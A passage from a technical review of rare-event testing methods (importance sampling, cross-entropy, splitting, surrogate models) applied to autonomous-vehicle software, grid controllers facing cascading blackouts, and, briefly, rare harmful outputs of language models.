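where M is the average of f(x) × w(x)² under the proposal. For this proposal, M/p² is about 5.5, so a 10% error takes 4.5/0.01, or about 450 runs. That is 7,000 times fewer than ordinary testing needs.

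The centre doesn't have to be exact. The estimate takes about 930 runs with the proposal centred at 3 and about 710 with it centred at 5, but 1.1 million with it centred at 8, even though almost every run then fails. Most real failures lie just above 4, and the curve centred at 8 produces disturbances of 4 no more often than the original curve does. In a test of 450 runs, it would typically produce no disturbance below 5, and the estimate would be about 50 times too low. A high failure rate in the test is therefore weak evidence of a good proposal, because the failures also have to be the common ones.

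### The cross-entropy method

With one disturbance and a known failure threshold, an evaluator can choose the centre by eye. For harder problems, the cross-entropy method automates the choice by moving the proposal towards the failures in rounds. In each round, it draws scenarios from the current proposal, runs them, and selects the most dangerous, such as the worst 10%. It then refits the proposal to those scenarios, using their weights so that the naturally common ones have the most influence. The rounds continue until the worst 10% are all failures.

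In the example, the worst 10% of ordinary disturbances exceed 1.3, and refitting the curve to them moves its centre from 0 to 1.8. The worst 10% of draws from the new curve exceed 3.0, and refitting to those moves the centre to 3.3. In the next round, more than 10% of the draws exceed 4, so the method refits to the actual failures. This moves the centre to 4.2, which also needs about 450 runs. The method does not require sampling ordinary disturbances until a failure occurs, which has a probability of 3 in 100,000, but it does require the size of the disturbance, or some other continuous margin, to rank the safe runs.

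O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied this method to complete driving software in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They trained models of human drivers on videos of American highway traffic and used them as the operating distribution. The proposal altered the other drivers' behaviour and every vehicle's starting position and speed, with the shortest time to collision as the margin. It produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary sampling. This gain is modest next to 7,000, partly because the proposal had to cover many variables at once and O'Kelly and colleagues restricted the search to keep the weights stable. The gain grew as the events became rarer.

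### Predicting failures with a surrogate model

When each run is slow, an evaluator can fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the controller's results, and use it to choose the next runs. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did this for a neural network that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera image. They varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

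The surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts the chance of failure at every combination of angle and distance, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round adds three runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failures. After 333 rounds (999 runs), the network had failed 571 times, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced about 6 failures in the same number of runs.

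That estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions on a grid of 500 by 500 points, weighted by how often each combination of angle and distance occurs in real approaches, so an error in the predicted boundary causes an error in the probability. On three invented problems with known answers, the error was below 1%. But a grid with 500 values for each of ten variables would have about 10²⁷ points, so most driving or power-grid tests would need a different way to sum the predictions. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which they chose by hand.

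### Proposals that react to the situation

A drive or flight involves a new disturbance at every step, and a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so small changes compound. If a proposal shifts 200 independent normal disturbances by half a standard deviation each, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Almost all runs then have negligible weights, and the estimate depends on a few enormous ones that the test will probably never draw. Splitting avoids this problem by restarting simulations from intermediate stages, and it needs no proposal. Importance sampling can reduce the problem with a proposal that depends on the current state and shifts the disturbances only when doing so is likely to affect the outcome.

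Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network that reads the current state and gives a bell curve for the next disturbance. The evaluator doesn't need a formula for the simulator's physics. Given the same disturbance, the physics follows the same probabilities under both distributions, so those terms cancel and the weight contains only the disturbances:

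w = product over all steps of d(disturbance | state)/q(disturbance | state)

where d is the assumed natural distribution. Training keeps a set of simulated runs and repeatedly offers a replacement for each one. A replacement with a higher weight always gets in, and one with a lower weight gets in with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights. These weights include a bonus for coming close to failure, so the set gradually comes to resemble the true failures, and the network learns to imitate it.

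The method was compared with three others on four simulated systems that fail between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs. Each trial used 50,000 runs, in which ordinary testing would produce one to three failures on average. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials.

| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
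| Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent network | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The reference values came from 10 million ordinary runs and are uncertain by 4% to 7%, so the comparison can barely measure errors as small as 6%. The cross-entropy error for the pendulum is more worrying than its size suggests, because every trial gave about half the true value with very little scatter. The proposal had pushed the pendulum in only one of the two directions it can fall. The reinforcement-learning method in the third row, by Corso and colleagues, also adapts to the state, so adapting to the state isn't enough if training fails to find a good proposal.

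### Dense reinforcement learning

The best-known application to driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trains the surrounding vehicles, called background vehicles, to test a car. Background vehicles normally follow a model of human driving based on large collections of real trips in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: left and right lane changes, and 31 levels of acceleration or braking.

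The test leaves nearly all of this unchanged. At a dangerous moment, a formula called the criticality measure identifies the background vehicle that most threatens the car under test, and that vehicle's most threatening manoeuvre. A neural network then sets ε, the probability of that manoeuvre, and the vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining 1 − ε in their natural proportions. Suppose a driver in that position would cut in 1 time in 10,000, and the network raises the chance to 1 in 10. The test multiplies the run's weight by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, if the vehicle cuts in, and by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, if it doesn't. At all other moments the factor is 1, which keeps the weights from growing very large over a long drive.

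The network has to learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is worth making, and its reward follows from the variance of the estimate. That variance is the average of f(x) × w(x)² under the proposal, minus p². Since p² doesn't depend on the proposal, only the first part matters. Training data come from a separate distribution, b(x), and the same average over those data is the average of

f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × [p(x)/b(x)]

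The reward is this quantity with a minus sign. It is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty is largest when the crash is common in natural traffic but rare under the current proposal. To reduce the penalty, the network has to make such crashes more likely. Because a higher average reward means a lower variance, Feng and colleagues didn't need hand-written rules about what counts as a good test.

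Ordinary reinforcement learning can't learn from this reward because of the curse of rarity, which Liu and Feng later formalised. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical states, in which nothing the background vehicles do would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the critical ones together. In practice, it uses the criticality measure to estimate whether a crash could happen within about a second, and keeps the states where one could.

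In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in from the right and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused a collision. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between and joining the remaining ones puts the two manoeuvres next to each other in the training data, so credit for the crash passes directly from the lane change back to the cut-in. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the method discarded 99.3% of all steps and learned to cause crashes. The same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the steps.

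### Why the network must not collect its own data

Feng and colleagues tried training the network on-policy, using runs generated by its current choices. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate, even though the network had seemed to be improving during training because it caused more and more crashes.

In on-policy training, the network's own samples determine which crashes it is penalised for. If it stops generating one kind of crash, that kind disappears from the data and so does the penalty, even though the true variance has gone up. In effect, training rewards the network for leaving out the crashes that are hardest to estimate. Feng and colleagues prove that the best distribution for collecting data is proportional to q*(x)²/q(x), where q is the current proposal and q* is the best possible one. This distribution gives more weight to crashes that the current proposal undersamples,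 whereas on-policy training generates even fewer of them.

Nobody can calculate the best distribution for collecting data either, because it depends on q*. Feng and colleagues instead used a fixed rule in which the chosen vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise drives naturally. The network has no effect on what this rule collects, so the network's errors can't keep events out of the data. The rule worked in every setting they tried, though it isn't optimal, and they found that other small percentages also worked.

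### How much testing it saved

In the basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues counted how many tests it took for the 90% confidence interval to extend no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Ordinary testing took 190 million tests, while testing with the trained traffic took 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer.

The crash rate can be used to check the first figure. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so keeping it within 30% of the estimate requires a relative error of 0.3/1.645, or 18%. That takes (1.645/0.3)², or about 30, expected crashes. At 1.58 crashes per 10 million ordinary tests, 30 crashes would take about 190 million tests. Importance sampling reduces the distance required from 47 million miles to 23,000.

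The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common but reduced the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold, because the crashes' weights varied a lot. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough, roughly a tenth of the 91,000 needed. The 91,000 figure leaves out the training runs, which used 500 processor cores. However, the same trained traffic was later used to test a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing, without any retraining.

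To check for bias, Feng and colleagues compared the weighted results with 234 million ordinary tests. The crash rates agreed to within the precision of the comparison, but the ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the 90% interval on their rate is about ±27%. The agreement for individual crash types is based on even fewer crashes.

The method also worked on other roads. It cut the number of tests needed from 8.9 million to 3,760 for a busy German roundabout, and from 1.7 million to 1,800 for drives of 25 kilometres, about the length of an American commute.

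Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, in virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million ordinary tests on each. These reductions of over 100,000-fold are the most striking in the study but the least informative about real roads, because the team used simplified traffic models to avoid the roughly 10,000 laps the full ones would have required. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests covered its decisions but not whether its cameras and lidar would have detected the traffic.

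### What "unbiased" means

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the accelerated test has the same average result as ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. Being unbiased in this sense does not show that real traffic behaves like the simulation.

The team built its simulator on SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator whose default drivers are designed never to crash. With those drivers, importance sampling would have been unbiased relative to the model, but the estimate would have been far too low because the model gave dangerous behaviour a probability of zero. Replacing the default drivers with models based on real trips made the estimate more meaningful, but any errors in the new models still carry over into it. The study varied other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left out weather and many other conditions.

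O'Kelly and colleagues had made the same point in 2018, that the probability is only meaningful if the evaluator can estimate how other drivers behave. They also noted that recordings of human traffic don't show how people respond to an automated car. If drivers cut in front of driverless cars twice as often as they cut in front of each other, crashes caused by cut-ins will be about twice as common as the test predicts, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

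### Later work on driving, other controllers and language models

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed safety test that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call it the Driving Intelligence Test. It estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic, using importance sampling to make crashes more frequent. They pair it with a fixed set of exercises modelled on a human driving test, because driverless cars also fail in ordinary conditions. They cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes checks that the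 simulated traffic has realistic rates and types of crashes. These are useful, but crashes between human drivers can't show how people behave around a driverless car.

A proposal may also work badly because the evaluator designed it around a different controller. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) update the surrogate during the test. They draw a fixed share of scenarios from the operating distribution and the rest from those in which the surrogate predicts failure. Importance weights correct the surrogate's training data for the uneven draws. In a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, updating the surrogate over 10,000 tests raised its score for picking out failures from 0.12 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Mixing three surrogates and adjusting their shares gave 0.54. However,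 one of the three had been trained on the agent under test, and an evaluator with a new controller wouldn't have such a surrogate. The experiments used games and a simulated walking robot, and measured how well the surrogate found failures rather than how accurately it estimated their rate.

The same mathematics applies to rare outputs of language models, where one response in a billion might delete a database. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model as the proposal, trained to produce the unwanted output more often. The weight is the probability of the whole response under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For one family of test events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of training.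 With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average, which is rough but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method works on the much larger models that people use as agents.

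### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test, as the proposal centred at 8 showed. The usual error bars are little help in detecting this, because they are calculated from the spread of the weights in the sample, which is misleadingly small when the sample has missed the large weights. The exact binomial limits used for an operating record don't apply either, because a weighted failure doesn't count as exactly 1.

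Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds for any number of runs. They first cap the weights by drawing a share α of the scenarios from a distribution aimed at failures and the remaining 1 − α from the operating distribution. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Each scenario's sampling probability is then at least 1 − α times its probability in real use, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the draws come from the operating distribution, the largest possible weight is 2.

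With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is then no higher than

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

where Z is the importance sampling estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. The middle term shrinks when the proposal is good. The last term covers large weights that the sample may have missed.

The test of the limit used a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the new limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary testing, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The improvement is small, and a failure rate above 1% is far higher than the rates that matter for disasters.

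The last term is a serious obstacle when failures are rare. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/n, and the defensive mixture makes W at least 1. Proving that a failure probability is below one in a million would therefore take at least 8.6 million runs, even if the controller never failed. By the rule of three, 3 million ordinary runs without a failure would be enough. The guarantee therefore removes the advantage of importance sampling in the cases where ordinary testing would take too many runs.

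An evaluator can lower the limit by showing that failures happen only where the weights are small. At the crossing, if collisions occur only when the pedestrian, the van and the ice coincide, no collision under the original proposal can have a weight above 0.0008, and the last term falls to about 0.007/n. A few thousand runs would then support a limit close to the true rate of one in 10,000. But the evaluator would need separate evidence that the car never hits a pedestrian on a dry road with a clear view, and getting that evidence from test runs alone would take as many ordinary runs as before.

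## Testing grid controllers against cascading blackouts

A national grid has thousands of lines and transformers that can fail, and in a cascade each outage makes the next more likely. To estimate how often a controller would allow a blackout, an evaluator needs a simulator that can follow a cascade from the first outage to the last, and a way to simulate the rare cascades that cause blackouts without running billions of harmless ones.

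### How a cascade simulator works

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, describe a typical simulator. It starts with a snapshot of demand and generation and disconnects the lines that fail at the outset. If this splits the grid into islands, the simulator adjusts the generators in each island and cuts off customers where there is still too little power. It then calculates the flow on every remaining line. If ρ is a line's flow divided by its limit, an overloaded line trips with probability

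2(ρ − 1)

when ρ is below 1.5, and always trips at or above that level. The simulator recalculates the flows after each round of trips and stops when no line is overloaded. The result is a list of lost lines and an amount of lost load.

Suppose four identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 260 megawatts to a city. If one fails, the other three carry 87 megawatts each, so this part of the grid passes an N-1 check. If two fail together, the remaining two carry 130 megawatts each, and each has a 60% chance of tripping in the next round, so there is an 84% chance that at least one trips. If only one does, the last line has to carry all 260 megawatts and trips too.

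A steady-state model jumps from one settled state of the grid to the next. The simplest kind uses a DC power flow, which treats every voltage as normal and ignores reactive power. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) used a DC simulator that runs a cascade on a model of the Polish grid in under half a second. An AC power flow includes voltages and reactive power, but still only for settled states.

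Steady-state models are reasonable for cascades in which lines overheat. In records of real cascades, successive groups of outages typically come 10 to 20 minutes apart, so the grid has time to settle between them. The Iberian grid, however, separated from its neighbours less than half a minute after the first transformer tripped. Simulating such a fast cascade requires a dynamic model, which calculates the motion of generators and the response of voltage controls and relays at time steps of a small fraction of a second.

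| Failure | DC steady-state | AC steady-state | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded lines trip one after another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voltage settles outside its limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voltage collapses | No | The calculation finds no solution | Yes |
| Plants trip within seconds on high voltage | No | Only roughly | Yes, if the model includes their relays |
| Generators fall out of step | No | No | Yes |

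When an AC calculation finds no solution, the evaluator learns little else. Zhou and colleagues record such a run as a system failure. In *Multi-Period Sparse Optimization for Proactive Grid Blackout Diagnosis*, Ma, Sen Biswas and colleagues (2025) instead add imaginary sources of current at as few points as possible until a solution exists. This locates the weak points, but it doesn't show how the collapse would unfold or how many customers would lose power.

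Dynamic models take much longer to run than steady-state models and need details, such as relay settings, that operators often lack. An evaluator could use a steady-state model to pick out dangerous cases and run only those in a dynamic one. But screening with a DC model would miss an overvoltage cascade. Neither a steady-state nor a dynamic model will reveal a faulty relay unless the modeller includes the fault.

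### Searching for small sets of outages

A grid of 3,000 lines has about 4.5 million pairs of lines, 4.5 billion groups of three and 3.4 trillion groups of four. At 0.4 seconds per simulation, one processor could check the pairs in three weeks, but it would need 57 years for the groups of three and about 43,000 years for the groups of four. These times are for a single snapshot of demand and generation, and a year has 8,760 hourly snapshots.

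Nearly all of these combinations are harmless. The Polish model has 2,896 lines and transformers, which make about 4.2 million pairs. Only 540 of those pairs, about one in 7,800, black out at least 5% of the load.

Random Chemistry, the search method that Rezaei and colleagues used, finds small combinations of outages that cause a blackout by starting with a large set and narrowing it. It disconnects 80 components at random, which usually causes a blackout, and redraws the set if it doesn't. It then tries random subsets of 40 until one also causes a blackout, and continues with subsets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 attempts at any size fail, it starts again with a new set of 80. Once it has five components, it checks every pair among them, then every group of three, and so on until it finds the smallest set that still causes a blackout. On the Polish grid, this took about 47 simulations per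 successful search, including the failed attempts.

Repeating the search thousands of times produces a long list of dangerous sets. The rate of repeats shows how many are still missing. If there are N sets and every search is equally likely to find any of them, i searches will find on average

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^i]

different sets. Rezaei and colleagues found that a more flexible curve fitted their results better. Three separate series of searches all gave a total of 540 dangerous pairs, which an exhaustive check confirmed. For groups of three that contain no dangerous pair, the estimate was about 64,000, of which the search had found 38,212.

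### From dangerous sets to risk

The list becomes an estimate of risk when the evaluator multiplies the size of each blackout by the probability of the outages that cause it. For sets of k components,

risk ≈ (N/F) × Σ (blackout size × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)

where N is the estimated number of dangerous sets, F is the number found, the sum covers the sets found, and each p is the chance that a component is out of service. A line that fails once a year for an hour has a p of 1/8,760. A pair of such lines that causes a 5,000-megawatt blackout therefore contributes 5,000 megawatts × (1/8,760)², or about 0.065 kilowatts.

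The estimated risk for the whole Polish grid was about 50 kilowatts, the average load lost to large blackouts at any moment. The method was over 100 times faster than Monte Carlo testing. After a million simulations, its 95% interval ran from 50.1 to 50.4 kilowatts, while the Monte Carlo interval ran from 44.5 to 62.8. The method's interval was slightly too narrow because it didn't include the error in the count of dangerous triples. After 20 million simulations, a better count had moved the estimate to 50.5.

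Dividing up the risk can also show what to fix. Halving the outage rates of three lines cut the risk by 33%. The risk sometimes fell as demand rose. At moderate demand, the cheapest way to run the grid relied on distant power stations and loaded the long lines heavily, while at high demand more of the power came from local plants. On a smaller test grid, the risk of very large blackouts was greatest at about 70% of normal demand. Testing a controller only at peak demand on that grid would miss the most dangerous hours.

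These figures assume that lines fail independently. Under that assumption, dangerous groups of three accounted for only 0.8% of the risk, even though they outnumbered dangerous pairs by more than 100 to one. If instead there is a 1% chance, when one line fails, that a storm has also taken out a particular neighbour, the two lines are 88 times as likely to fail together as they would be under independence. If the same storm takes out a third line too, all three are about 770,000 times as likely to fail together.

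In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) added this kind of dependence to Random Chemistry. They made the correlation between two outages decay exponentially with the distance between the lines, and tested this on the Polish grid and on an invented 10,000-bus grid laid out like the western United States. As the correlation increased, so did the total risk and the share of it that came from groups of three outages. Dangerous pairs also tended to be much closer together than harmless ones, so shared causes raise the risk further. The real positions of the Polish lines aren't public and had to be inferred from the network's layout, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

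### Splitting a cascade into stages

Random Chemistry assumes that a given set of outages always leads to the same blackout. In a simulator where overloaded lines trip at random, the same start can end in many ways, and splitting is a better fit. An evaluator chooses a series of increasingly serious stages, such as 5 trips, 10 trips, 20 trips and a blackout. If no run can reach a stage without passing through the ones before it, the probability of a blackout is

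P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ is the chance of reaching the first stage, and each later p is the chance of reaching a stage from the one before.

The evaluator runs n simulations from the start and saves the state of the grid whenever one reaches 5 trips. New simulations start from the saved states with fresh random numbers, and the evaluator saves the state of each one that reaches 10 trips. This continues up to the blackout. At each stage, the fraction of runs that reach the next threshold estimates the probability of reaching it from the previous one. The product of these fractions estimates P, the probability of a blackout.

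By the formula for Monte Carlo testing, the squared relative error of each fraction is (1 − p)/(np). When the errors are small and independent, the squared relative errors of the factors in a product add up. With four stages, the relative error of the whole estimate is therefore about

√[(1 − p₁)/(np₁) + (1 − p₂)/(np₂) + (1 − p₃)/(np₃) + (1 − p₄)/(np₄)]

If each of four stages has a probability of 0.1 and gets 1,000 runs, each adds 0.9/100, or 0.009, to the squared relative error. The total is 0.036, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 has a relative error of about 19%. Ordinary simulation would need 10,000/0.036, or about 280,000 runs, to match the accuracy of these 4,000. The number of stages matters less once there are several, since the same 4,000 runs would give an error of 31% with two stages and 19% with eight.

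These figures are idealised because they assume that all the states saved at a stage are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that only one in ten of the grids that reach 5 trips can go further, and that those always do. About 100 of the first 1,000 runs reach 5 trips, and about 10 of those, give or take 3, can go further. That variation alone produces an error of 30%, and restarting each saved state more often won't reduce it. Stages therefore need to be defined by how close the grid is to collapse. A count of trips may not measure this, since losing five minor lines can matter less than losing one major one.

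Splitting also requires randomness after the simulation starts. In the simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used, chance affects only the initial outages, so a run restarted halfway would unfold the same way every time.

Published speed-ups for cascades are much smaller than the 70-fold gain in the idealised example. Rezaei and colleagues report speed-ups of 2 to 10 times in earlier studies that used variance reduction, the family of methods that includes splitting and importance sampling. In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016), Guo, Liu and colleagues note that others had already applied splitting to blackouts, but object that each stage may still need a huge number of runs because a grid has so many possible states. They suggest combining splitting with importance sampling.

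### Making every step of a cascade more likely

One form of sequential importance sampling multiplies each component's chance of failing at each step by a factor η, up to a cap, and corrects the result with importance weights. With η at 1.5, a cascade of ten failures becomes about 58 times as common in the test as in the original model.

On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 24,000 megawatts of demand, 2,000 runs of this method gave almost the same probabilities as 50,000 ordinary runs for blackouts below 1,000 megawatts. The ordinary runs produced no larger blackouts, while the weighted runs produced blackouts of up to 1,400 megawatts, with an estimated probability of nearly 10⁻⁸. Raising η to 2 produced blackouts of over 2,000 megawatts but made the estimates for small ones less precise.

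The 25-fold saving is credible because the ordinary runs provide a check. The figure of 10⁻⁸ has no comparable check. Reaching those blackouts is useful in itself, but the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted runs and could be wrong by a large factor.

Guo and colleagues also tested a real provincial grid in China with 1,122 buses and 52,000 megawatts of demand. For blackouts above 3,000 megawatts, the variance of the estimated probability was one-twentieth of that from the same number of ordinary runs, but for blackouts above 1,000 megawatts it was about 40% higher. An evaluator therefore has to decide which size of blackout matters before choosing η.

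### Contests for software that runs a grid

None of these estimates includes a learned controller. Researchers have mostly tested such controllers in separate work that grew out of contests. In 2019 RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests in which teams submit software agents to run a simulated grid. The contests soon moved to Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules. By default, an agent can rearrange one substation and switch one line every five minutes. Lines that stay overloaded too long disconnect automatically, and the game ends if any customer or generator loses its connection.

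The first contest used a grid with 14 substations. In 2020 the organisers moved to a grid with 36 substations and about 65,000 possible actions, then to one with 118 substations. That year they also added an opponent program that attacks power lines. Later contests added alarms for a human operator and an energy mix imagined for 2050.

Agents that rely on learning alone have rarely won these contests. Many successful agents use a neural network to shortlist actions, try each one in Grid2Op's built-in simulation and take the best. In 2022 the second-placed team used brute-force search after failing to do better with reinforcement learning, and the third-placed agent involved no learning. Human operators also check actions before taking them, which is sensible, but these agents check theirs with the same simulated physics that determines their score, so the contests can't show how they would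 cope if their model of the grid were wrong.

On the RL2Grid benchmark, which also runs on Grid2Op, performance drops quickly on larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms, with and without simple rules based on operators' practice, such as doing nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. On the 14-substation grid, the best combination kept the power on for 99% of a simulated month. With maintenance and an opponent that disconnects random lines, the best combinations kept it on for 29% of the month on 36 substations and 28% on 118, or about eight days. These were the easiest versions of the tasks, with only 50 switching actions available.

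### Disturbing what the agent observes

An agent can also fail because its measurements are wrong. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) propose ways to measure how well agents handle such errors, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires robustness in high-risk systems without specifying how to assess it. They alter the agent's inputs but not the simulated grid. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its performance and its choice of actions despite the altered inputs. Resilience covers how far its performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

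Researchers tested an existing agent on a 14-bus grid over 35 episodes of up to 28 days each. When random data faults had a 20% chance of appearing at each step, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with correct data. It also coped well with a program that changed readings by up to 10% at every step, a limit meant to avoid detection. But a learned attacker, which chose when and how to attack, cut the agent's survival time to less than 30% of normal. An evaluator who had tested only random faults would have badly overestimated the agent's robustness.

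The learned attacker could also replace readings with zero or a huge number, which a control room might well notice. The result is a good reason to protect and cross-check measurements, but it doesn't show how often bad data would cause a blackout.

### Agents that try to stop a cascade

In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) trained a controller to compare possible actions. For training data, they took 2,860 grids that had just lost one or two lines and replayed each under eight different actions, with everything else unchanged. A neural network learned to predict the next five steps after each action. The controller ranks the actions by predicted grid failure, then by predicted cascades, then by the highest line loading. It carries out the top-ranked action, observes the result and ranks the options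 again.

They tested it on 90 episodes not used in training. The last column of the table gives results for a planner that compared the same actions using the simulator instead of the network's predictions.

| Result over 90 episodes | No action | Trained controller | Planner using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failures | 53.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Cascades | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Interventions per episode | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

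The improvement over doing nothing is far too large to be chance. The controller and the planner differ by only one episode. The 95% interval for the controller's failure rate runs from about 6% to 21%. The controller caused no failures in the 42 episodes that would have ended safely without it, but the rate at which it causes such failures could still be as high as about 7%.

One case Liu and Tian describe is less reassuring than the totals. A line was carrying 1.8 times its limit, and the controller correctly chose to reconnect another line. This reduced the highest loading to 0.87, though the controller had predicted 1.73. The next-best action's predicted loading was only 0.014 worse, a gap less than half the network's average error, and that action led to a cascade in the simulator. Liu and Tian fairly argue that the ranking matters more than the exact numbers, but a ranking with such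 small gaps could easily be wrong on an unfamiliar grid.

Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to take more drastic action. After each round of trips, it can deliberately disconnect one line to stop the cascade from spreading, or do nothing, which it did most often. They ran it in 1,000 simulated cascades with random demand and starting outages on a 14-bus grid, and again on a 118-bus grid. On the larger grid, it clearly reduced the number of lines lost and the number of rounds, but the load lost, which matters most to customers, fell only slightly. They attribute the small drop to the reward, which gave lost load less weight than the other two measures.

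### Why these scores aren't blackout rates

Liu and Tian measured their 12.2% failure rate on a very fragile grid. Every episode began with the loss of one or two lines, and more than half ended in failure if the controller did nothing. An operator following the N-1 rule would not normally run a grid in that condition. Fragile episodes are useful for comparing controllers because failures are common enough to count. Converting the failure rate into blackouts per year would require knowing how often a real grid gets into such states.

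The opponents raise the same difficulty. They disconnect lines to make the task harder, without reproducing the rates at which lightning, storms and faulty equipment disconnect real ones. An agent that survives 28% of a month against such an opponent might do much better or much worse in real service. Marchesini and colleagues recommend checking every single-line failure, or designing opponents against the particular agent under test. Either would make the test more thorough, but neither would show how often the agent would fail in real service.

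The tests are also small. Even if the controller had passed all 90 episodes, a failure rate of about 3% would still have been plausible by the rule of three.

Running more episodes wouldn't reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that in the contests, the environment handles voltage control and balances generation with demand, so agents are never responsible for preventing the kind of failure that blacked out Spain and Portugal. RL2Grid disconnects a line after more than two overloaded steps (ten minutes), whereas real relays can act in seconds. Real grids can also have thousands of buses, and the demand and generation data in these benchmarks are synthetic.

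### Putting an agent inside a rare-event estimate

Splitting could connect the work on agents with the work on cascade risk. Each run would begin with an hour of demand and weather drawn from the grid's record and outages generated at realistic rates, including those from storms that take out neighbouring lines together. The agent would act at its normal pace as the cascade developed. Whenever a run reached a new stage, the simulator would save everything that affects what happens next, including the relays' timers and the agent's memory, and start new runs from that saved state.

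Stages based on lost load or automatic trips would measure progress toward a blackout more fairly than stages that count all disconnected lines. If every disconnected line counted, an agent like the one Zhou and colleagues trained would seem to be approaching a blackout each time it cut a line to prevent one. The agent's choices complicate importance sampling less, because their probabilities cancel out of the weights as long as the test changes only the outage probabilities.

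The evaluator would then repeat the estimate with the agent switched off, or with the grid's existing controls in its place. Suppose a blackout follows 1 in 10,000 starts without the agent and 1 in 40,000 with it. If each estimate has a 19% error, their ratio has an error of about 27%, small enough to show a real improvement. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 million runs for the same comparison.

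Random Chemistry could add a list of specific weaknesses. Rezaei and colleagues note that it works with any simulator that reports the size of a blackout. The simulator could include an agent, as long as the agent always responds the same way to the same conditions. The evaluator would then compare the dangerous pairs found with and without the agent. An agent that removed 400 of the Polish grid's 540 dangerous pairs but created 50 new ones would reduce the total, but the operator would still need to know about the new ones.

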